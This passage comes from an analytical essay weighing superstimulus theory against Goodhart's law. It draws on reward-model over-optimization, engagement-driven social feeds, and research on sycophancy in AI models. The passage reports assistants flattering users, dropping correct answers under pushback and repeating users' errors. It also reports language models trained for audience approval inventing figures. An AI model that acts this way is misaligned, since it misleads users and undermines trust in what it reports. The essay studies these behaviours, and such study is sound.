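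They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart and illustrate it with answer length. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy then scores longer answers higher without limit, and training lengthens the answers past the point where length helps. They had seen this problem in other experiments.

Their experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work with newer ones supports the general picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

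√min(log M, K)

where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization buys nothing and risks making the answers worse. Data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%.

In these experiments the researchers could see the peak because they had the gold score. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose system in advance, so there should be a limit on how far developers optimize one. Developers can partly address this problem by collecting fresh human judgements during training and stopping when they get worse, but this works only for harms that raters notice while they are rating. *Proxyeconomics, a theory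 and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives a general reason why raters miss many harms: information about long-term outcomes arrives too late to go into a proxy. A rater has to judge advice before anyone has followed it, just as a journal has to accept a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate.

### An example with one feature

A made-up case shows how a reward model that looks accurate can push outputs far outside their usual range. Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in warmth, w, which in the original model follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores each answer 0.5w. The developer trains the assistant to maximize its average score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model.

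To find the best possible result of this training, multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(score/0.1) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(w) ∝ exp(−w²/2) × exp(0.5w/0.1) ∝ exp(−(w − 5)²/2)

This is a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The answers vary as much as before, but their average is now five standard deviations warmer. The original model would produce an answer at least that warm about once in 3.5 million tries.

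Now suppose the true value of an answer is w − w²/4, so that some warmth improves it but too much makes it worse. If the mean warmth is m and the standard deviation is still 1, the mean true value is m − (m² + 1)/4. The table shows the results of training with different penalties.

| Penalty weight | Mean warmth | KL divergence | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
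| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A penalty of 0.25 would have produced the best answers. With the chosen penalty of 0.1, the score is higher and the answers are worse than if the developer had done nothing. The reward model's preference for warmth was reasonable for the original model's answers, about 98% of which would have improved with a little more warmth, but the reward model extended that pattern to answers unlike any it had learned from. The gain in true value has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with α = √2 and β = 1/2, because the assumed value of warmth is quadratic.

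The calculation would be the same if w were length or the number of bullet points instead of warmth. If the answers also varied independently in a second feature that the reward model weighted at 0.1, training would shift that feature by one standard deviation while it shifted warmth by five. The features with the largest weights grow most, but Goodhart's law doesn't predict the weights. A developer can measure them by studying the raters or the reward model. A theory of what receivers respond to could predict them, and the superstimulus account is supposed to be such a theory.

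### The person and the reward model

In the warmth example, the true value could fall in two ways. People might find the new answers cloying and prefer the old ones, in which case training has exploited only the reward model. Or they might prefer the new answers and be worse off for it, perhaps because the warmth makes them trust bad advice. The extra warmth is a superstimulus for people only in the second case.

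The over-optimization curves are evidence of a gap between the reward model and the rater's judgment. The gold model stands in for the human rater, so a fall in its score represents the rater liking the answers less. If the answers were superstimuli for the rater, the gold score would keep rising while something it doesn't measure got worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, which fooled the people giving the feedback.

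An output can exploit a reward model without anyone noticing anything odd. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples, which are specially prepared inputs that look ordinary to people but that a machine learning model interprets very differently. Similarly, an answer might get a high score because of a phrase that readers don't notice.

Models and people sometimes share a weakness. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reports that adversarial examples made for image models also affect human perception. This is some reason to suspect that text that exploits a reward model might influence readers too, but images are very different from conversation, so the idea needs to be tested on people.

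To test whether an exaggerated answer appeals to people or only to the reward model, a researcher can show it and an ordinary answer to people whose choices did not help train the model, and ask which they prefer. If they prefer the ordinary answer, the exaggeration works only on the reward model. If they prefer the exaggerated one, it works on them too, and the researcher still has to find out whether it leaves them better or worse off.

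### Six predictions

The animal research, together with what people have claimed about AI, suggests six predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | What should happen | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Training exaggerates cues to which people already respond | The features that grow most are ones that leave people indifferent |
| Shape | People's preference keeps rising along intensity dimensions and peaks near familiar values along rearrangement dimensions | The two kinds of dimension show no such difference |
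| Thin copies | Outputs keep the cue and lose the substance that used to come with it | Under continued training, the substance grows along with the cue |
| Convergence | Separately built systems exaggerate the same cues | Systems with separate data and raters exaggerate unrelated features |
| Time course | With repeated use, the appeal fades but people keep seeking the output | Enjoyment and seeking rise and fall together |
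| Resistance | People respond less where responding costs them something | People who notice the cost respond as strongly as ever |

To test a prediction about direction, researchers need to list the cues before they look at the trained system. The list could come from experiments that don't involve AI, such as studies of how people react to flattery from other people. It would be circular to take the cues from the system's outputs and then conclude that people must respond to them.

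The prediction about shape is the most specific of the six and comes from Ghirlanda and Enquist's review of animal experiments. In the warmth example, the peak at 2 was an assumption, and Goodhart's law gives no reason to put it there rather than at 1 or 10. Testing the prediction requires comparing several levels of each feature, not just warm with cold.

Training is most likely to produce the cue without the substance when the cue is easier to produce. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) argues that optimizing for approval leads to "artificial intimacy without contingency", in which the user feels understood but doesn't get the specific and sometimes uncomfortable feedback that teaches people how they affect others. This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and training need not always work this way. If the easiest way to seem accurate is to be accurate,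 training a model to seem accurate will also make it more accurate.

Convergence is hard to establish because AI companies may use similar data, hire similar raters and copy one another's products. Reward models may also share flaws that have nothing to do with people. If adversarial examples can carry over from an image model to a human, two models could easily share a weakness. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the worry that AI content could converge on superstimuli far more potent than today's social media. Finding the same cue in two products would be very weak evidence for that.

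The time course comes from research on addiction, not ethology. That research separates liking something from wanting it. The gull experiments even suggest the opposite time course. Chicks that had seen a model too often pecked at it less, so their seeking faded along with whatever appeal the model had.

The prediction that people will develop resistance comes from the models of cuckoos and their hosts. People can learn to resist much faster than a host species can evolve resistance, but only if they notice the harm, which may appear weeks after an agreeable wrong answer. Defenders of the theory could use this condition to explain away any failure to adapt, by saying that people hadn't noticed the harm. A fair test would need separate measures of whether people noticed the harm and whether they adapted.

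Reward models can adapt too, when developers retrain them on fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score if their curves held at each stage. Retraining would therefore remove some of the reward model's own errors, but it would not correct for cues that work on the raters, who would favour those cues again in the fresh comparisons.

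### A simulation of thin copies

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) describes a simulation in which a search for engagement produces thin copies. An agent moves around a grid of 64 squares and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physiological needs such as shelter, then safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that drops by 1 at every step and can be refilled on certain squares. The agent attends to its most basic unmet need and goes to the most appealing square it remembers for that need. It stays there until the need is full or a more basic one has run out.

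In the supportive version of the grid, the more appealing squares also met needs faster. Lehman then added squares for belonging that were more appealing than the ordinary ones but met the need more slowly, much as scrolling through a feed may soothe a lonely person without giving them company. The agent chose these squares even though the ordinary ones were still available.

This hurts the agent because the added squares fill a need too slowly. An ordinary square adds 7 points per step while the need loses 1, so an empty need fills in about 17 steps. With a square that adds points at a quarter of that rate, the net gain is only 0.75 points per step, and filling the need would take 133 steps. A more basic need goes from full to empty in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave before its need for belonging is full, and it seldom gets as far as esteem. Across 40 runs, the slower the added squares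 worked, the fewer needs the agent met.

Optimizing for engagement can produce such squares without anyone designing them on purpose. In another experiment, Lehman started from the supportive grid and used a genetic algorithm to vary the number of squares and the appeal and speed of the added ones, keeping the grids with the highest engagement. At first, engagement rose and the agent also met more of its needs. Then the algorithm reached higher engagement by adding many very appealing squares that barely met the need for belonging. From then on, as engagement rose, the agent's other needs were met less. When Lehman had the algorithm optimize for flourishing instead, measured by how many of its needs the agent met, engagement rose too, because the agent spent less time wandering.

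A company that checked on its users early in the search for engagement would find that more engagement went with better lives, and might reasonably conclude that engagement was a safe target.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. Lehman made appeal and benefit separately adjustable, so the algorithm could raise one while lowering the other, and he calls the result intuitive given the assumptions. The agent also follows fixed rules, so it can't learn that an appealing square is a disappointment and start to resist it. Only the belonging squares had adjustable appeal, so the simulation couldn't show which cues a search would exaggerate if it could adjust others too.

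### Whether Goodhart's law already covers the list

Lehman calls the added squares super-stimuli, but Goodhart's law describes the whole experiment just as well. Engagement was a proxy for flourishing, and optimizing engagement meant that it no longer tracked flourishing. A sceptic can use Goodhart's law to explain most of the six predictions too.

Suppose we already know from studying raters that they tend to favour warm, confident and agreeable answers. Goodhart's law then implies that training will exaggerate these traits (direction) and that the answers can lose accuracy in the process (thin copies). Raters at different companies have much the same biases, so the companies' models should develop similar traits (convergence). We would expect resistance from anyone who learns from bad experiences, and the prediction about time course comes from addiction research. On this view, the examples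 of geese and gulls are memorable but add no predictions.

The sceptic can also argue that superstimuli are themselves cases of Goodhart's law. A goose uses size and roundness as proxies for an egg, and the soccer ball scores well on both. *The sterile society* explains that animals use proxies because pursuing a complex goal directly often takes too much energy and computation. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) treats proxy failure as a risk in all goal-oriented systems, with examples from machine learning and ecology as well as teaching to the test.

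I find most of this convincing, but it doesn't dispose of shape.

 

Known biases describe how raters choose among ordinary answers, but not how they will respond to answers outside that range. If raters prefer an answer with two compliments to one with none, and a slightly informal answer to a formal one, someone who knows both biases and Goodhart's law can predict that training will add compliments and informality. The superstimulus account also predicts how raters will respond as these features increase. If compliments lie on an intensity dimension and informality on a rearrangement dimension, raters should keep preferring more compliments well beyond the usual number, but turn against informality soon after it passes the familiar level. A different result would refute the superstimulus account but not Goodhart's law.

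The prediction about direction is also riskier for the superstimulus account than for Goodhart's law. If training mostly exaggerated quirks that only a reward model responds to, that would still be a case of Goodhart's law, but it would contradict the superstimulus account's claim about people. The predictions about thin copies, convergence and resistance do less to separate the two accounts, since the sceptic expects them as well. If the prediction about the time course proved correct, we would learn something important about users, but that prediction comes from research on addiction.

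### Classifying a dimension before the test

The shape of the preference curve can distinguish the accounts only if researchers can say beforehand which dimensions are intensity dimensions and which are rearrangement dimensions. Physical energy provides a measure of intensity for light and sound, but the warmth of a sentence has no such measure. No result could then count against the prediction, because a defender of the theory could call warmth an intensity dimension if people's preference for it kept rising and a rearrangement dimension if the preference peaked.

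Even the gull experiments have this problem. A thicker rod stimulates more of a chick's eye, so thickness looks like an intensity dimension, but in Ross-Smith's tests pecking peaked at a medium thickness and then fell. That could count against the theory, or it could mean that thickness changes the rod's shape and belongs with the rearrangement dimensions, and the pecking data can't settle which is right.

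One workable rule for text is to ask whether a writer can add more of the feature without taking anything else away. Compliments pass this test if the answer can get longer, but informality fails it because making a sentence more informal removes formality. The classification therefore depends on the format. In an answer of fixed length, each extra compliment displaces a sentence of advice, so compliments become a rearrangement dimension, and people's preference for them should peak much sooner. Researchers could test this by varying the number of compliments with and without a length limit.

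Researchers would still have to publish their classification of intensity dimensions before collecting any choices, and ideally have it made by people who don't know which result would support the theory. If those people can't agree on whether warmth is an intensity dimension, the superstimulus account makes no prediction about the shape of people's response to warmth.

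## Feeds trained on clicks and watch time

Most large platforms rank the posts in a feed, such as the For You page on X or TikTok, by predicting what the viewer will do with each one, so the ranking system searches for whatever draws the strongest response. X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its ranking code for outsiders to see how it does this.

### How X ranks posts

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. In August 2026 X released far more, including the weights it gives to different signals. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

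*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer traced the new code with the help of AI, describes what happens when someone opens the feed. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions about this particular viewer, such as how likely they are to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or block its author. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

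score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and w₁ is its weight. X then adjusts the scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. The 50 highest-scoring posts go through a final set of checks, and the viewer sees 35 of them.

A viewer's response to a post can become training data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the models learn from records of how people engaged with earlier posts. Developers don't have to specify what makes a post engaging. If people tend to reply to insults, a model will learn to predict replies to insults, and the feed will show more insults.

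The table below applies some of the August 2026 weights to two invented posts. One is a friend's photograph of a bicycle she repaired, and the other accuses a political party of rigging an election. I made up the probabilities. The positive weights come from thespacelab.tv's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), and the "not interested" weight comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code.

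| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Accusation: probability | Accusation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.8% | 0.040 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
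| **Total** | | | **0.082** | | **0.127** |

The viewer is three times as likely to like the photograph, but the accusation ranks higher because it should draw more replies, quotes and shares. It would still rank higher if it came from a stranger, which would cut its score to 75% of 0.127, or 0.095. But the order depends heavily on the negative signals. If the chance of the viewer choosing "not interested" rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, the accusation's score would drop to about 0.04 and the photograph would rank higher.

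A like, which is a form of approval, has one of the smallest positive weights in the table, and the largest weights are for explicit disapproval. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply probabilities for one viewer rather than counts of past actions, and that they are larger for rare actions partly to make up for their rarity. The weights therefore don't mean that X values one report as much as 468 likes, a claim that spread widely after the release.

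X also adds 0.004 for each second it expects the viewer to spend looking at a post. If the sum uses raw seconds, ten extra seconds would add 0.04, half the photograph's total. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave such signals out, because optimizing for them favours trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

### Selection, adaptation and generation

Ranking selects from existing posts, so it can show people the most exaggerated signals already there but can't create new ones. A feed can also lead to more extreme posts by giving creators a reason to make them or by training a model to generate them.

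Suppose a feed picks the 35 angriest posts out of 3,000, and anger follows a normal distribution. The chosen posts will average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. This is a large bias, but the feed is only selecting from posts that already exist, like someone who searches a colony for the biggest natural eggs and gives them all to one gull.

Now suppose that creators imitate the posts that do well. Each day they close a tenth of the gap between the average post and the average displayed post, and posts vary as much as before. The average then rises by 0.26 standard deviations a day. After ten days, the displayed posts average 5.2 standard deviations above the original mean, which only about one post in ten million would have reached at the start. The drift would presumably stop somewhere, because real creators care about other things besides reach and readers get tired of anger.

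Facebook's 2018 ranking change gives some evidence that creators adapt. That January, the company announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", hoping to show people more from friends and family. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, the new score gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. European political parties complained, according to the same documents, that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output, and blamed the algorithm.

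That estimate comes from people with a grievance and has no comparison group. It also shows a change in the mix of posts rather than in their intensity. A party can attack its opponents more often without making any attack harsher than the ones people had already seen, and only harsher attacks would count as new signals.

X seems to have met the same problem. Mick reports that it now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. He also reports that X describes the label for replies as stopping predicted replies from counting towards the post's ranking, but he could not confirm that this penalty was active. X also raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72 over successive releases. A platform can therefore change the score when creators exploit it, whereas the gulls' nervous systems could not make such a change during an experiment.

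### What Twitter's ranking amplified

People choose whom to follow, and some follow angry accounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger in a feed comes from the algorithm. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for each person. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, which were shown in random order.

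The ranked posts were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also left people feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The table shows the results for anger and for whether participants wanted to see posts like these, in the same units.

| Effect of Twitter's ranking | All posts | Political posts only |
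|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they liked its political posts less than the ones they would have seen without the ranking. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people stayed on the site longer when they had the ranked feed. So for political posts, the ranking matched people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

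This audit is the best evidence that feeds exaggerate cues people already respond to. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they didn't infer what attracts people from what Twitter amplified. They drew partly on a theory by the psychologist William Brady and others that feeds exploit a human bias towards prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information. However, their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the comparison covers a single moment.

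Hostile posts can be superstimuli even if people reply because they hate them, since a strong response need not involve liking. Tinbergen's sticklebacks attacked models with red bellies, which doesn't imply that they enjoyed seeing red. The results for political posts do count against the stronger claim that people will choose the exaggerated version when an ordinary one is available, because people chose the ordinary one when Milli and colleagues asked them.

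The researchers also re-sorted about twenty posts per person by whether that person wanted to see posts like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that learned from considered judgements instead of clicks could therefore still show people plenty of hostility toward the other side. Milli and colleagues note that they had very few posts to choose from, and that Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them.

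### Experiments that changed the feed

To test whether angry posts affect people's politics, academics working with Meta gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that these users spent much less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in how they felt about the opposing party. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

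More recent experiments have found some effects. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-sort the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

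Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions to the right. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

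The disagreement is smaller than it looks because making a feed chronological changes many things at once and can add political posts, while the extension changed only hostile political posts. Milli and colleagues add that the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds could not detect the effects of creators writing differently in response to ranking.

Attitudes are a poor test of the superstimulus account. A plaster egg changes what a bird does while the egg is there, and the account doesn't predict that the bird will think differently about eggs afterwards. The drop in time people spent on the platforms once the ranking was gone is the more relevant result from 2020. It shows that the ranking held their attention, but it doesn't show whether exaggerated cues were responsible. A feed that showed people more posts about their hobbies could have had the same effect.

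### Users who want to stop

People often spend longer on a feed than they mean to, which is the main reason it seems natural to compare feeds to candy bars. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain this behaviour without assuming that feeds exaggerate any signal. They compare it to eating potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

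In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries straight on to the next one. They call p "moreishness". Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to continue. It still wants more with probability q after each post, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of a post until then, and W the value of doing something else with the time. The expected number of posts viewed, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

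T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the thoughtful side wants. The second covers the posts viewed after that, when the impulsive side keeps going and the user loses W on each one. If the expected benefit is negative, the thoughtful side doesn't open the app.

With q = 0.8, v = 1.4 and W = 1, the results are as follows.

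| Moreishness, p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that saw only the middle column would think it was improving its product until the user abruptly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

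Moreishness can be good for users, because posts that tempt people may also be better posts. Suppose a post's value rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.4 + 0.8p. The user's benefit then climbs from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.84, where engagement peaks at just over 10 posts. Up to p = 0.5, making posts more moreish helps both the company and the user.

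There is good evidence for the conflict this model assumes. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks. Use fell by 39% and stayed below normal after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly habit. They gave others an optional tool for setting their own daily limits, and this group cut its use by about 16% over twelve weeks. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

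They also found that people are only partly aware of these problems. This weakens the objection, made against Yudkowsky's essay, that people will avoid a product they know is too tempting.

None of this requires a response that evolved for something else. A feed could be moreish because the clips are short and the next one starts by itself. The model of a two-sided user therefore explains overuse and regret at least as well as the superstimulus account, with fewer assumptions. But the model leaves out content. It treats moreishness as a number that the platform can raise, and doesn't predict that raising it will produce angry posts rather than some other kind of content. The two accounts are compatible, and a list of cues that people respond to would fill this gap.

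### Training models to win an audience

Of the three routes, only generation does without human creators. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to produce text like the version the majority had picked. In some runs, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

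Training made the models slightly better at winning. In the social media task, Qwen's best version beat the untrained model about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts that contained figures missing from the source article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. This 188.6% increase in disinformation is the paper's most quoted result. Llama also won more often after training, but its share of such posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

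The most consistent change was in the campaign statements, where phrases such as "fight for the people" became more common in both models, with both training methods and both audiences that El and Zou tried. The rates of invented figures and of encouraging dangerous behaviour varied with the audience and sometimes fell.

The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The experiment therefore shows what GPT-4o mini picks when it plays a role, and a simulated user can't waste an evening, get bored or regret anything. If populist phrases win, the reason may be that people respond to them, or that the model associates them with votes because its training data includes so many campaign speeches. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text in its own style,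 and that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

El and Zou tested one of their trained models, a version of Llama, on 38 people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to what the simulation had predicted. This is some evidence that simulated audiences can predict people's choices, but the statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent even though they came from 38 people and 49 products.

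The training that produced this model raised the share of misleading pitches from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more in every thousand, which is far too few for deception to explain the six-point lead in sales. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, such as livelier phrasing, which the study didn't measure. To find out which changes persuaded people, researchers would have to add them to a description one at a time, as Ross-Smith did with the features of the red rod.

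### Feeds of generated videos

In late September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, and OpenAI launched a similar app called Sora. Interest in Sora faded within months, although many people had expected feeds like these to be the purest superstimuli so far. OpenAI announced that the app had reached a million downloads in under five days, even though users needed an invitation. But Appfigures, a firm that tracks apps, estimates that monthly downloads fell by about a third in December and then by almost half in January. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

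Sora's closure is weak evidence that people had stopped enjoying it, because video is expensive to generate. Download figures count new users rather than time spent. Sora is also an indirect test of the comparison, because people typed the prompts for its videos and the feed chose among the results. The app gave creators a powerful new tool, but it didn't train a video model on each viewer's watch time. A feed that did so would be much closer to the experiment in which an algorithm evolved images to excite a monkey's neurons.

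A controlled experiment with text also found that generated content can put people off. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans discuss set topics in groups of five, some with AI writing tools and some without. All four tools made comments longer and led to more dislikes. With two of them, participants rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Nobody had trained these tools on reactions from the discussions, so the results apply to generic AI text, and a system optimized for likes might do better.

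### Direction, thin copies and convergence

The prediction about direction has the most support, mainly from the Twitter audit, but a feed is an easy test for the superstimulus account. A feed's model predicts what people will do, so if its predictions are accurate, the posts it promotes must be ones that people respond to. An assistant's reward model, by contrast, can have quirks that people don't share. Someone who knew that Twitter rewarded replies, and that people reply to hostile posts, could have predicted the result from Goodhart's law. The superstimulus account adds only the list of cues, which Brady's theory supplied without reference to gulls.

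There is much less evidence for thin copies. Milli and colleagues measured anger and partisanship but not whether the ranked posts were less accurate or informative than the chronological ones, so their results can't show that the angrier, more partisan posts had less substance. The invented figures in Qwen's posts look like a thin copy, since a precise death toll makes a post seem well informed. But invented figures became rarer in Llama's posts under the same pressure.

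That difference is also evidence against convergence, because the two models had the same audience and moved in opposite directions. But both turned to populist phrases, which supports convergence, as does the fact that Twitter and Facebook seem to have rewarded hostility independently. Narayanan observes that two recommendation models trained on the same data by different methods behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method. Platforms with similar users should therefore promote similar posts.

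However, Twitter and Facebook also scored posts in similar ways, giving far more weight to replies or comments than to likes. Hostility may have spread on both because it provokes people to reply, rather than because it holds their attention. Repeating the Twitter audit on a feed that ranks by watch time alone would help distinguish these explanations. If that ranking also amplified hostility, the weight given to replies could not be the reason.

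## Assistants trained on ratings and comparisons

A feed can only show posts that somebody has already written, but an assistant writes its own answers, so its developers can keep adjusting it until those answers score well with the people who judge them. The best-studied side effect is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

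### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what else astronauts can see from there. The assistant produces one answer that goes along with the claim and adds some landmarks, and another that explains that the wall isn't visible from the Moon. A rater, who is usually paid, reads both and picks one.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r₁ for the agreeing answer and r₂ for the correction. Developers usually turn the gap between the scores into a predicted chance that the rater picks the agreeing answer:

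P = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the scores start out equal, the prediction is 50%. When the rater picks the agreeing answer, training raises r₁ and lowers r₂, with a larger change if the prediction was further off. It does the opposite when the rater picks the correction. Over many comparisons, these changes balance once the prediction matches the share of raters who chose the agreeing answer. If that share is 55%, r₁ − r₂ settles at log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

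The developer then trains the assistant to raise its average score minus a penalty for diverging from the original model, as in the earlier example about warmth. Maximizing this quantity multiplies the original odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.20/penalty weight). The table assumes that the original model agreed 20% of the time.

| Penalty weight | Agreeing answers if 55% of raters favour them | Agreeing answers if 45% of raters favour them |
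|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.4% |

Training aims for a high score rather than a match with the raters, so the slightly preferred answer increasingly replaces the other as the penalty gets weaker. An assistant that matched its raters would instead agree 55% of the time in the middle column, however hard the developer trained it. If the raters slightly prefer disagreement, training for a high score nearly eliminates agreement.

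### What raters and reward models favoured in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for sycophancy: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked if the assistant was sure, the assistants often switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

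The researchers then analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those labels. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of the rater's choice, though raters also favoured more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, roughly the size of the lean in the Great Wall example.

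Sharma and colleagues also compared convincing sycophantic answers with corrections, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

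People also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were crowd workers judging someone else's conversation, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them. They also had no internet access, and when they chose a sycophantic answer, it was probably because they believed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether raters can spot a well-written falsehood than about whether people enjoy agreement.

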